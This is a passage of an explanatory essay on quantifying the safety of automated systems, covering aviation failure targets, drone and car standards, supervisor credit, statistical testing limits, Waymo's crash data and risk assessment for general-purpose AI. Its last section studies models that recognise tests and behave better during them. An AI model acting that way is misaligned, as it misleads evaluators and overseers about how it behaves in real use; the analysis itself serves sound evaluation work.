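The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses the same numbers, and its defence of them partly avoids Harper's objection. The defence appears in a historical appendix to its circular AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

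The numbers go back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million hours and roughly estimated that 10% came from the design of systems. At first they set only a total of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all catastrophic failure conditions combined. They found it onerous and somewhat impractical to check this total by analysing every hazard, so they assumed there were no more than 100 catastrophic conditions and divided the total by 100, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982.

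According to the circular, the figures apply only to contributors to a hazard that are "statistically controllable", such as a part that wears out at a measured rate. The figures "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations", and meeting them is never enough on its own. If experience shows that a failure can happen, a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ does not make it acceptable. The FAA treats the figure as approximate and may accept a result up to three times higher.

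Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. The 10⁻⁹ target therefore mostly concerns combinations of failures.

This weakens Harper's objection, because a number that was never meant to predict the accident rate doesn't necessarily become wrong when the causes of accidents change. But the FAA says it has kept the values since Concorde because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. Those aircraft had pilots, so their record is evidence that redundant hardware, careful development and a trained crew are acceptably safe in combination. It can't show how safe the aircraft would be without the crew.

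The restriction to statistically controllable contributors also leaves out most of what worries people about intelligent systems. When a learned controller misreads a runway, the failure is systematic and not caused by wear. According to the JAA's guidance, its methods do not directly apply to software because nobody can feasibly assess the number and kind of errors that remain. For software, aviation relies on rigorous development instead, as IEC 61508 does.

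The rule against single failures may be a bigger obstacle than the numerical target. If one network locates the ground, and one error can destroy the aircraft, no calculated probability of error, however low, would normally satisfy the rule. Designers would need a second way of locating the ground that doesn't make the same errors.

### Crew errors without a number

When a system fails, the crew can often prevent an accident. The 1988 version of the FAA circular lists crew procedures among the techniques of fail-safe design, along with backup systems and failure warnings. A manufacturer that wants to rely on the crew must check that the aircraft gives the warning, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly in time.

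The 2024 circular says that quantifying the probability of crew errors is not currently feasible. Manufacturers must still consider the errors that crews are likely to make, but the analysis may assume that pilots respond correctly if they can recognise the failure and the response doesn't overload them. The FAA allows this assumption in quantitative assessments as well as qualitative ones.

Suppose the airspeed display fails once in 100,000 hours and the crew can land safely using other instruments. If the analysis assumes that they always succeed, this failure adds nothing to the probability of a catastrophe. If they actually fail once in 1,000 times, it adds

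10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸ per hour

which is ten times the target for one condition. To meet the target, crews would have to fail no more than once in 10,000 times, and measuring so small a rate would take a huge number of simulator sessions.

Leaving the number out is defensible if the alternative is to invent one, but the final figure of 10⁻⁹ then looks more precise than the evidence justifies. In 2006 the NTSB was particularly concerned about safety assessments that left out failures in the interaction between people and systems.

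On an aircraft without a crew, software has to notice that the airspeed reading is wrong and fly without it. The old analysis assumed that pilots would always succeed at this. Engineers can't assume the same of software, so they need evidence about how well it does this.

### What drone regulators did with the target

Drones forced regulators to decide what to do about Harper's problem. The pilot and air traffic control keep a conventional aircraft away from others, while a drone may rely on equipment to do this. *UAS / RPAS Airworthiness Certification* (2013), from the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment (EUROCAE), pointed out that the division of accident causes into 10% technical and 90% operational does not necessarily suit unmanned aircraft. They are more automated, and their remote pilots' errors may cause a smaller share of accidents. It recommended reviewing the ratio.

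In 2011, an international group of regulators had already drafted rules that kept the 10% for automated systems that take over a pilot's tasks, which the draft called a "synthetic pilot". Clothier and Wu (2012), in *A Review of System Safety Failure Probability Objectives for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, replied that a machine doing the pilot's job should get the pilot's share of accidents, not the equipment's. They thought the draft targets were probably too strict, because pilots' decisions cause most accidents.

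They also found that the same targets could be too lax, because the targets did not account for how many people were on the ground below. Their model multiplies the crash rate by the area in which a crash would kill people and by the population density. For the Predator B, a drone weighing up to 4.8 tonnes, the draft allowed one crash from these systems per 100,000 hours. At that rate, the drone would pose a greater risk to people on the ground than small conventional aircraft do wherever there were more than about 13 people per square kilometre. Over a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometre, the risk would be nearly 80 times that of small conventional aircraft. For the four drones in the study, the draft targets kept the risk acceptable over 99% of Australia's land but exposed at least 89% of its population to too much risk.

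Regulators have since used quite different inputs for different aircraft:

| Aircraft | All catastrophic conditions, per hour | Number of conditions | Each condition, per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airliners (JAA) | 10⁻⁷ | 100 | 10⁻⁹ |
| Light remotely piloted aircraft (EASA's *Equipment, systems, and installations* (2015)) | 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Small drones flown beyond the pilot's sight (2011 draft) | 10⁻⁴ | 100 | 10⁻⁶ |
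| Small drones flown within the pilot's sight (2011 draft) | 10⁻⁴ | 10 | 10⁻⁵ |

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says the count of about 10 is an assumption, and manufacturers must consult the agency early if it doesn't fit their aircraft. The total of 10⁻⁵ comes from multiplying the other two figures, and the count of 10 in the last row comes from the same calculation. The target for one condition varies by a factor of 10,000 across the table, so "the aviation target" is the target for large passenger aircraft. EASA also plans to apply 10⁻⁹ to electric air taxis flying over crowded areas, according to Vertical.

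Europe now bases its safety targets for many drone flights on harm to people instead of the share of accidents that systems cause. EASA (2025) sets a target for the whole operation of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, so that drones are no more dangerous to bystanders than conventional aviation. The drone itself can then fail more often where a failure is less likely to kill. In a comment that EASA published, S. Pizziol gave the example of the third of six risk grades, where about 1,000 losses of control would lead to one death. The target would then allow one loss of control per 1,000 flight hours.

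This largely removes Harper's difficulty, because a death counts the same whether a remote pilot, a broken motor or software caused it, but it doesn't give engineers a way to estimate the software's contribution. EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510* (2024) proposes limits of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸ for each catastrophic condition in the two highest-risk grades, but does not cover machine learning. Applicants who want to use machine learning should talk to the agency early.

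### Controllability in cars

ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, assumes a human is in control of the car when it rates hazards. It rates each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, describes how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter. Controllability, from C0 to C3, describes how easily the driver or other people involved could avoid the harm. At least 99% of drivers could do so at C1, at least 90% at C2, and fewer than 90% at C3.

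The three ratings together determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D, where D is the most demanding. For hazards rated at least 1 on each scale, engineers can get the level by adding the ratings. A total of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Hazards with lower totals need only ordinary quality management.

Suppose a fault cuts off the power steering. A crash could kill (S3), and cars turn on almost every journey (E4). If nearly every driver could still steer by pulling harder on the wheel (C1), the total is 8 and the level is B. In a car with no driver, the same fault might rate C3, raising the total to 10 and the level to D. The usual limit on dangerous random hardware failures then falls from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ per hour, and the standard requires more rigorous development.

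The steering and the road haven't changed. The driver was a safeguard the manufacturer didn't have to build. A backup motor could replace the driver's muscles, but engineers would have to develop and assess it too.

Removing the driver makes no difference to a hazard already rated C3, such as sudden full braking on a motorway if few drivers could avoid the resulting crash. It matters most for the many small faults that drivers correct without much thought. ISO 26262 also covers only malfunctions, leaving hazards that arise when nothing is broken to ISO 21448.

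### Human drivers as the benchmark

When there is no driver to rely on, regulators can require the machine to perform as well as a human driver would. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, includes a model of a competent and careful driver for situations such as another car cutting in. The automated car should avoid any collision that the model driver would have avoided. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, during which a car moving at 60 kilometres per hour travels 19 metres.

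Another benchmark is a positive balance of risk, which requires automated driving to cause less harm overall than human driving. In 2017, a German government ethics commission recommended this as a condition for licensing automated vehicles.

An automated fleet can pass one of these benchmarks and fail another. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in some region, and 60 would still die if every driver were sober, awake and careful. A fleet of automated cars that did the same driving and killed 70 would be safer than the actual drivers but not the careful ones. If the alternative were the present drivers, rejecting the fleet would mean 30 more deaths a year. Yet some of the 70 would die in crashes that any careful person could have avoided, and their families would hardly be satisfied with a lower average death rate.

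Even when the overall balance is positive, some road users may face more risk. Total deaths could fall from 100 to 70 while deaths among cyclists rose from 10 to 20. The competent-driver benchmark protects cyclists better if it is applied to each kind of situation, but only in situations that somebody thought to include. Its result also depends on where the comparison starts, which was the weakness of Waymo's comparison in the Santa Monica collision.

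Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses both ideas. It calls for safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer than they would otherwise be. The government planned to bring the full scheme into operation in the second half of 2027, so the approval system was still unfinished in 2026. UN Regulation No. 157 was already in force for the cars it covers. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles give an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or 2.5 deaths per billion kilometres at an average of 40 kilometres per hour. The United States has no federal approval process before release in which a benchmark could be applied.

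The EU figure happens to equal the JAA's total for all of an airliner's systems, but it counts deaths instead of accidents and covers the driving as well as the equipment. It therefore doesn't require an estimate of how many crashes are the driver's fault.

### How much credit a supervisor deserves

Many automated systems keep a person who is supposed to watch and step in. The natural way to include them in the calculation is

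rate of harm = rate of dangerous errors × chance that the supervisor fails to prevent the harm

A supervisor who fails one time in ten reduces the risk tenfold. To succeed, the person must notice the problem, have enough time to act and then do the right thing. If the chances of these three steps are 90%, 80% and 95%, the supervisor prevents 68% of the harm, so the risk falls only about threefold. This calculation leaves out the accidents that supervisors cause by stepping in when they shouldn't.

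The self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had an operator supervising it. The NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone for much of the trip and looked back at the road about a second before the impact. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so supervision was, in theory, an effective safeguard.

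Uber had made the car depend heavily on its human operator. It had stopped putting a second operator in each car, and it disabled Volvo's emergency braking system while its own software was driving. When the software detected an emergency, it held back hard braking for one second, partly to give the operator time to take over. But it did not warn her until a fraction of a second before the impact. The NTSB also faulted Uber for supervising its operators poorly.

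Attention tends to lapse during long monitoring tasks, so it would be a mistake to blame this on one careless person. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Watching a car that nearly always drives correctly is a similar task, with more distractions.

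Even people who get a clear warning need time to respond. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019) and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. A car going 100 kilometres per hour travels about 75 metres in that time. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device such as a phone. The average is a poor guide to the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Drivers may also take hold of the wheel before they understand the situation.

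UN Regulation No. 157 deals with this by requiring the car to keep driving after it signals the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car waits at least ten seconds in ordinary cases before it begins to stop. The driver doesn't have to spot the car's mistakes, but the car must detect when it needs help, and the driver's presence gives little protection against a mistake the car doesn't detect.

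EASA's 2024 proposal for drones allows credit for a remote crew if they can correct a failure in the time available without exceptional skill or too much other work. Manufacturers have to consider the crew's information, reaction time and training. The proposal assumes that each control unit handles one aircraft, and more requirements may apply if it handles several. Suppose one person supervises ten vehicles, and each needs help for two minutes an hour, at random times. Even a supervisor who never made a mistake would be late to help about a quarter of the time, because when one vehicle needs help, there is about a 26% chance that at least one of the other nine already needs attention.

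A supervisor may catch a smaller share of errors after a system improves. Suppose a prototype makes a dangerous error every 10 hours and its supervisor misses one in 100, so that harm occurs once in 1,000 hours. Engineers then improve the system until it errs once in 10,000 hours. If they assume that the supervisor still misses one error in 100, they will calculate one harmful event per million hours. But a supervisor who has seen nothing go wrong for months may miss half the errors, and harm would then occur once in 20,000 hours, 50 times as often as calculated. The improvement would still make harm less frequent, but by a factor of 20 rather than 1,000.

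A company could measure how much the supervisor reduces the risk by staging rare failures without warning, late in a shift, with the people and the version of the system it intends to use. Without such measurements, it should calculate the risk as if there were no supervisor.

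## Estimating failure probability from tests and field data

If a company can't rely on a supervisor, it has to show that the system's own failure rate is low enough. But what a failure rate measures is less obvious for a system whose failures are all systematic than for a switch that wears out.

### Where the randomness comes from

In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, gave a clear answer. A program's failures are unpredictable because its inputs are. If each input has a probability p of causing a failure, and the program receives K inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

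1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ ≈ 1 − e⁻ᴷᵖᵗ

A flight controller that receives ten inputs a second handles 360,000 of them in a ten-hour flight. The probability of failure on each input, p, has to be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the chance of a failure during the flight to be one in a billion.

The failure probability p depends on both the system and its operational profile, which is the relative frequency of the situations the system meets in real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a network that classifies photographs of pets and gets 95% of cats and 85% of dogs right. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Both calculations are correct, but the second failure rate (14%) is more than twice the first (6%) because the proportions of cats and dogs differ. Germany has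 about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Engineers can do this for a beam, because a beam that holds twice its normal load will almost certainly hold the normal one. Software has no equivalent of load. It usually fails because of an unusual combination of events, and passing a test of an extreme combination doesn't show that it will handle the ordinary ones.

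### How much testing a target requires

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of r per hour under its operational profile. The probability that it runs for t hours without a failure is e⁻ʳᵗ. Engineers who want 95% confidence make the test so long that a system failing at exactly the target rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through it without a failure:

e⁻ʳᵗ = 0.05, so t = ln 20 / r ≈ 3 / r

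A system that was worse than the target would have an even smaller chance of passing. The number of failure-free hours needed is therefore about three divided by the target rate:

| Target, failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one unit | Time with 1,000 units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ (the covered blade) | 5.3 million | 600 years | 7 months |
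| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (one catastrophic condition in an airliner) | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The 95% is the probability that a system failing at exactly the target rate would fail at least once during the test. It isn't the probability that a system that passes meets the target, which also depends on how likely the system was to meet it before the test. The formula also assumes that the test reproduces the operational profile, that the testers notice every failure, and that nobody changes the software during the test. Allowing for one failure raises the amount of testing needed from 3 divided by the target rate to about 4.7 divided by the target rate.

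Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion by calculating the average wait for the first failure. For a system with a one in a billion chance of failing in a ten-hour flight, the wait would be more than a million years when testing one unit and 114 years when testing 10,000 at once. Such equipment was so expensive that engineers could rarely test more than ten units.

Engineers can also repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, but reaching the target this way can still take far too long. In an earlier experiment, the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each repair divided the probability by about four, so the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. By then, the 23rd fault would be so rare that it would take about 340,000 years to appear.

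The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find, and repairing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, while the total running time grew nearly twelvefold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a worse fault than the one it removes.

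The testing time depends on the number of inputs, so it can be far shorter for systems that receive very few. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system with the same target received one input a day, and each test took a tenth of a second, the testing would take 1.3 years instead of more than a million. They thought this was little help for flight control, which receives at least ten inputs a second. The calculation is more useful for a safety function that rarely has to act.

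### What earlier evidence can add

Assessors usually know something about a system before testing begins. Bayesian statistics lets them express this knowledge as a prior probability and update it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini used this approach to find out how much each kind of evidence contributes.

They started with an assessor who has no prior knowledge at all. For this person, the probability that a system will run for another t hours, after t₀ hours without a failure, is

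t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and about a one in a million chance of surviving another billion. An assessor can conclude from those 1,000 hours that the system will probably last a million hours only if they almost believed it before the test.

That belief could come from the developer's record. If all n of a developer's previous products met their target, and the assessor knows nothing else, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has an 8% chance of missing its target. Even this estimate is optimistic, because nobody can have observed ten products for long enough to know that they failed less than once in a billion hours. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful when a company with a good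 record in conventional software builds its first neural network.

Most assessors would find it hard to justify a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Researchers at City, University of London developed conservative Bayesian inference so that assessors would not need one. The assessor states only the belief that the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with that belief.

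Suppose engineers are 90% sure, from their knowledge of the design, that a system fails no more than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, and they need to show that its rate is no higher than 10⁻⁴. In the worst case, the rate is exactly 10⁻⁵ if they are right and only just above 10⁻⁴ if they are wrong, because then a test has the most trouble telling the two apart. Each failure-free hour raises the odds that the system meets its target, and after t hours the odds are

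9 × exp((10⁻⁴ − 10⁻⁵) × t) to 1

where exp(x) means e to the power x. The odds start at 9 to 1, which is 90%, and the engineers need 19 to 1 to be 95% sure. That takes about 8,300 hours, compared with 30,000 by the simple formula.

The method helps much less with the aviation target. If the engineers are 90% sure that the rate is no more than 10⁻¹⁰ and want to be 95% sure that it is no more than 10⁻⁹, the required test time falls from 342,000 years to about 95,000. After a year of testing one unit, their confidence that the rate is no more than 10⁻⁹ would still round to 0.9000.

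Prior belief affects the estimate much more if the software might have no dangerous faults at all. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that careful development is evidence that software has no such faults, not evidence of any particular failure rate. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a program is free of dangerous faults. If it has run for a year without failing, the chance that it will fail in the next year is at most 2.6%, whatever its failure rate would be if it did contain a fault. The assessor with no prior knowledge would put the chance at 50%.

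This could be a good argument for a short program that closes a valve, but it doesn't work for a pedestrian detector, because nobody can credibly claim that a network will never miss a pedestrian. Wiesbrock assumes that a learned system will always make some mistakes.

### What driverless cars have shown so far

Automated vehicles now provide more field data than any other intelligent system that controls a dangerous machine. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, the company's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The numbers of crashes below follow from the percentages and differences it publishes:

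| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An injury of any severity | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| A serious injury or a death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |

The last row has the largest reduction but the least data. With three observed crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number over that distance runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction in serious crashes could be from 85% to 99%, even if the human figure is exactly right. The count could also rise, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown until it obtains the report.

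Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, checked Waymo's record independently in *Rise of the machines*. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts to the US regulator, while human drivers often don't report real crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with nonfatal injuries, it is 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32).

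These judgements were subjective, but other methods gave results in the same direction. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison, over 7.1 million miles, that found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with injuries. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Bodily injury claims were 92% less frequent than for human drivers in general and 90% less frequent than for people driving the newest cars. It is hard to think of a flaw in the data that would produce all these results.

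Some of the benefit has little to do with driving skill. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty when they crashed, so fewer people could be hurt. There are also too few crashes of rarer kinds to estimate their rates precisely. Waymo's cars had three collisions with cyclists, a rate 19% higher than that of human drivers, but the interval runs from 62% lower to more than three times the human rate.

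Waymo has reduced some kinds of crash much more than others. In Waymo's figures, injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48% and now make up nearly half of its injury crashes. In the two-vehicle rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, the Waymo was in front in 13 and behind in two. As expected from Harper's argument about the environment, other people's driving accounts for a larger share of the harm as the car's own mistakes become rarer.

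### Why deaths are harder to measure than injuries

Teoh and colleagues recorded no fatal crashes for Waymo in 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one every 45 million miles. At that rate, 50 million miles of human driving would result in 1.1 fatal crashes on average, with a 33% chance of none. The absence of fatal crashes was therefore almost no evidence that Waymo's cars were less deadly than human drivers.

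By June 2026 the same rate would have produced about six fatal crashes. Waymo's category of serious injury or death contains about three crashes, and the company doesn't publish how many were fatal. If all three were, human drivers would do as well 15% of the time, so the difference from six could easily be chance. If none were, human drivers would do as well only about 0.25% of the time. This calculation is rough, because the human rate comes from earlier years and somewhat different places. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths.

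The EU's indicative limit for fully automated vehicles, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, would be harder to demonstrate because it requires 30 million hours without a death. At an average of 40 kilometres (25 miles) per hour, that is about 750 million miles, nearly three times the distance Waymo had covered.

A large reduction in injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely, since the same collisions cause both, but it can't establish how large the reduction in deaths is. A fleet could avoid thousands of minor collisions and still have a rare fault that makes a vehicle drive at full speed into a stationary lorry. If that happened once in 500 million miles, the present data would probably not include a single case.

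All these figures also apply only to a particular operational profile. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five urban areas with little or no snow, and excludes freeways. It pools all the company's software versions, although evidence about one version only partly applies to the next. The figures do not apply to other companies. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 comparable crashes of Cruise cars operating without a driver, but could not calculate a rate because only Waymo publishes the necessary mileage. Cruise has since stopped operating driverless taxis.

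Testing can reveal an unsafe system much faster than it can confirm a safe one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate, and showed only six of the 14 driving skills tested. A system as safe as a human driver would have about a 0.1% chance of crashing in its first 330 miles, so a single crash in that distance would have been strong evidence that Autoware.Universe was less safe than a human driver.

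### Modelling the environment

Waymo's cars encounter a realistic mix of situations while carrying passengers, but a railway that wants to run driverless trains can't wait for millions of incidents with people on the tracks. In September 2026, Wiesbrock proposed modeling the operational profile statistically and drawing test cases from the model.

The engineers first list the kinds of things a train can meet and the properties that matter, such as the weather, the curve of the track and the state of a signal. They divide each property into classes, such as strong, moderate, weak and calm for wind, so that every possible situation belongs to exactly one combination of classes. Next they estimate how common each class is and how the properties depend on one another. For example, there are fewer pedestrians on rainy days. An algorithm turns these estimates into a probability for every combination.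 Wiesbrock calls the result a probabilistically extended ontology.

If a company says that its system detects people on the track with a sensitivity of 99.9999%, it is claiming that the system will miss at most one in a million of the people who are on the track in the expected environment. If the testers used mostly people in bright clothing at midday, their result would apply to a different environment.

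Three million randomly drawn cases without a miss would support this claim with 95% confidence. But a system that misses only one person in two million, and so is twice as good as it needs to be, would have just a 22% chance of passing such a test. Wiesbrock therefore also gives a formula that limits the chance of rejecting a good system. If both kinds of mistake may happen 5% of the time, and the probabilities are small, the number of cases needed is about

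n = 1.645² × (√p + √p₀)² / (p₀ − p)²

where p₀ is the highest acceptable miss rate and p is the rate that the developers expect. With p₀ at one in a million and p at half of that, n is about 32 million.

If a train meets a person on the track once in 1,000 hours, a system that misses one in a million of these people will miss one person in a billion hours. Testers can therefore support a claim about a billion hours with 32 million cases, because they skip the hours when nobody is on the track. This is the exception that Butler and Finelli identified. But no railway has photographs of 32 million people on its tracks, so Wiesbrock recommends generating the cases by simulation.

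The estimated miss rate depends on the probabilities in the model. Suppose engineers assume that one in 1,000 of the people on the track is there at night in fog, and the system misses one in 5,000 of those people. These cases add 2 × 10⁻⁷ to the overall miss rate, a fifth of the allowed 10⁻⁶. If the true share is one in 100, they add 2 × 10⁻⁶, and the system exceeds the allowed rate however well it performs in daylight. Engineers can correct the estimate without new tests by giving the foggy cases more weight, but only if they know the true share.

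An acceptable average can also hide an unacceptable result for some people. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a system is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses light-skinned people at far below that rate but dark-skinned people at twice that rate, so it roughly meets the limit on average if the two groups are equally common. He concludes that testers must show the required rate for each group separately, which multiplies the number of cases.

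Ideally, engineers would keep dividing the classes until the system was equally likely to fail in every situation within a class. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible to do systematically, but says that any approximation of the real environment is better than none. Experiments with a simple example support using his approach over tests that ignore how often each situation occurs. They don't show that a model of a real railway could be accurate enough to support a claim of one miss in a million.

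### Simulators and situations nobody has met

Littlewood and Strigini revisited the testing limit in 2011 and found that it still held. Faster computers let engineers simulate far more hours than before, but engineers now had to ask whether the simulated surroundings were right and whether the program that marked each result as a success or a failure could be trusted.

A simulator can reproduce only the kinds of event that its builders included. If it omits a share m of the situations that occur in real use, the true failure probability is

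(1 − m) × failure probability in the simulated situations + m × failure probability in the omitted ones

Suppose the simulator omits one situation in 100,000, and the system fails in 10% of those. These failures add 10⁻⁶ to its failure probability, which would use up the train's entire allowance. Running the simulator for longer doesn't help, because it improves only the estimate of the failure probability in the situations the simulator includes. The omitted situations are also likely to be harder, since the developers probably trained the system on the same kinds of event they thought to simulate.

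Waymo simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. It reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the cars would prevent many of the deaths that people cause. The simulations can't reveal fatal crashes that only an automated car would cause, because they start from crashes between human drivers.

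Johnson (2018), in *The Increasing Risks of Risk Assessment*, doubts whether engineers can state likelihoods for intelligent systems. For more than forty years, safety engineers had decided where to focus their effort by estimating how likely each accident was and how bad it would be. Johnson argues that both estimates become hard to make when a controller has to use its past training to respond to a new situation.

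Statistics can help estimate how often new situations arise. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a simple way to do this, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. If each of 100,000 journeys brought one event, and 50 kinds of event occurred exactly once, the chance that the next journey will bring a new kind is about 50 in 100,000, or 0.05%.

The second unknown is what the system will do when it meets something unfamiliar, and the past journeys contain no examples of this. Without a theory that predicts a neural network's behaviour as mechanics predicts a brake's, the cautious assumption is that the system will fail every time. On that assumption, the failure probability is at least 0.05% per journey, far too high for a taxi. Justifying a lower figure requires other evidence that the system copes with unfamiliar things, for example by slowing down or stopping.

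Johnson's doubt is therefore strongest for systems that often meet new situations and have no safe way to stop. It matters less for systems in narrow, stable environments, such as a camera that inspects bottles on a production line.

### Risk assessment for general-purpose AI

A general-purpose AI model encounters a wider range of situations than almost any other system, and nobody can specify its operational profile in advance. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) nevertheless proposes a way to quantify its risks, using methods adapted from the nuclear and aerospace industries.

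Analysts work out which sequences of events could damage a nuclear plant's reactor core and multiply the probabilities along each one. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the main pump then fails one time in 100, and the backup pump also fails one time in 100, the core is in danger once in ten million years (10⁻³ × 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ a year). Analysts can take the pump figures from the records of many similar pumps.

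Wisakanto and colleagues explain that this doesn't carry over directly because a neural network has no parts with separate failure rates and may fail in ways that nobody included in a diagram. Their assessors start instead from the model's capabilities, knowledge and access, and trace the paths from there to harm in society. They also work backwards from possible harms. For each path, they choose one band for likelihood and another for severity. A workbook then combines these estimates into a report card.

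The bands for failure probability are coarse, for example a factor of ten wide, because there is too little data for anything more precise. Assessors choose them after considering test results, any inspection of the model's internals, experience with comparable systems and expert advice. They must also record their assumptions. Unlike the measured failure rate of a pump, the numbers are therefore informed judgements.

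An invented example shows how wide the estimated range can be. Assessors might put the chance that someone will try to steal patient records with a model's help at between 10% and 100% a year. They then give the attempt a 1% to 10% chance of getting past the model's safeguards, and a 1% to 10% chance of succeeding after that. Multiplying the three ranges gives between one theft in 100,000 years and one in 100 years. If the acceptable limit is one in 1,000 years, this range is too wide to show whether the model meets it.

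Recording the bands still has advantages over an unexplained verdict that the risk is low. A critic can see that the second step depends on a test of the safeguards and ask for a better test. Comparing two versions of a model may also be easier than estimating the risk from either, since errors that affect both partly cancel out. But one of Strigini's conditions for trusting expert judgement is that the experts find out whether their estimates were right, and these assessors rarely do. Their total also covers only the paths they listed.

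### Models that recognise a test

Many of these estimates rely on tests of how a model behaves, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Conventional software can do this too. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that behaviour deliberately, so investigators could look for it in the code, but a language model could acquire such behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

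Suppose testers run the same dangerous scenario with several generations of a model. The newer models do harm less often, but they also mention more often that they are being tested. They may be better behaved, better at recognising tests, or both.

A simple formula separates the two explanations:

observed rate = share of runs recognised × rate when recognised + share not recognised × rate when not recognised

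Suppose an older and a newer model would both do something harmful in 10% of runs that they take to be real, and never in runs that they recognise as tests. If the older model recognises 20% of the tests and the newer one recognises 80%, testers will see harmful behaviour in 8% of the older model's runs and 2% of the newer one's. The newer model will appear four times safer, even though both would cause harm equally often in real use.

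Tests can also overestimate the probability of failure, because a model that believes nothing in a test is real might do things that it would never do to a real person. Testers could check for this by telling the model that the person is real and seeing whether it behaves better. If it doesn't, they have some reason to doubt that it thought its actions were harmless, although it may not have believed them.

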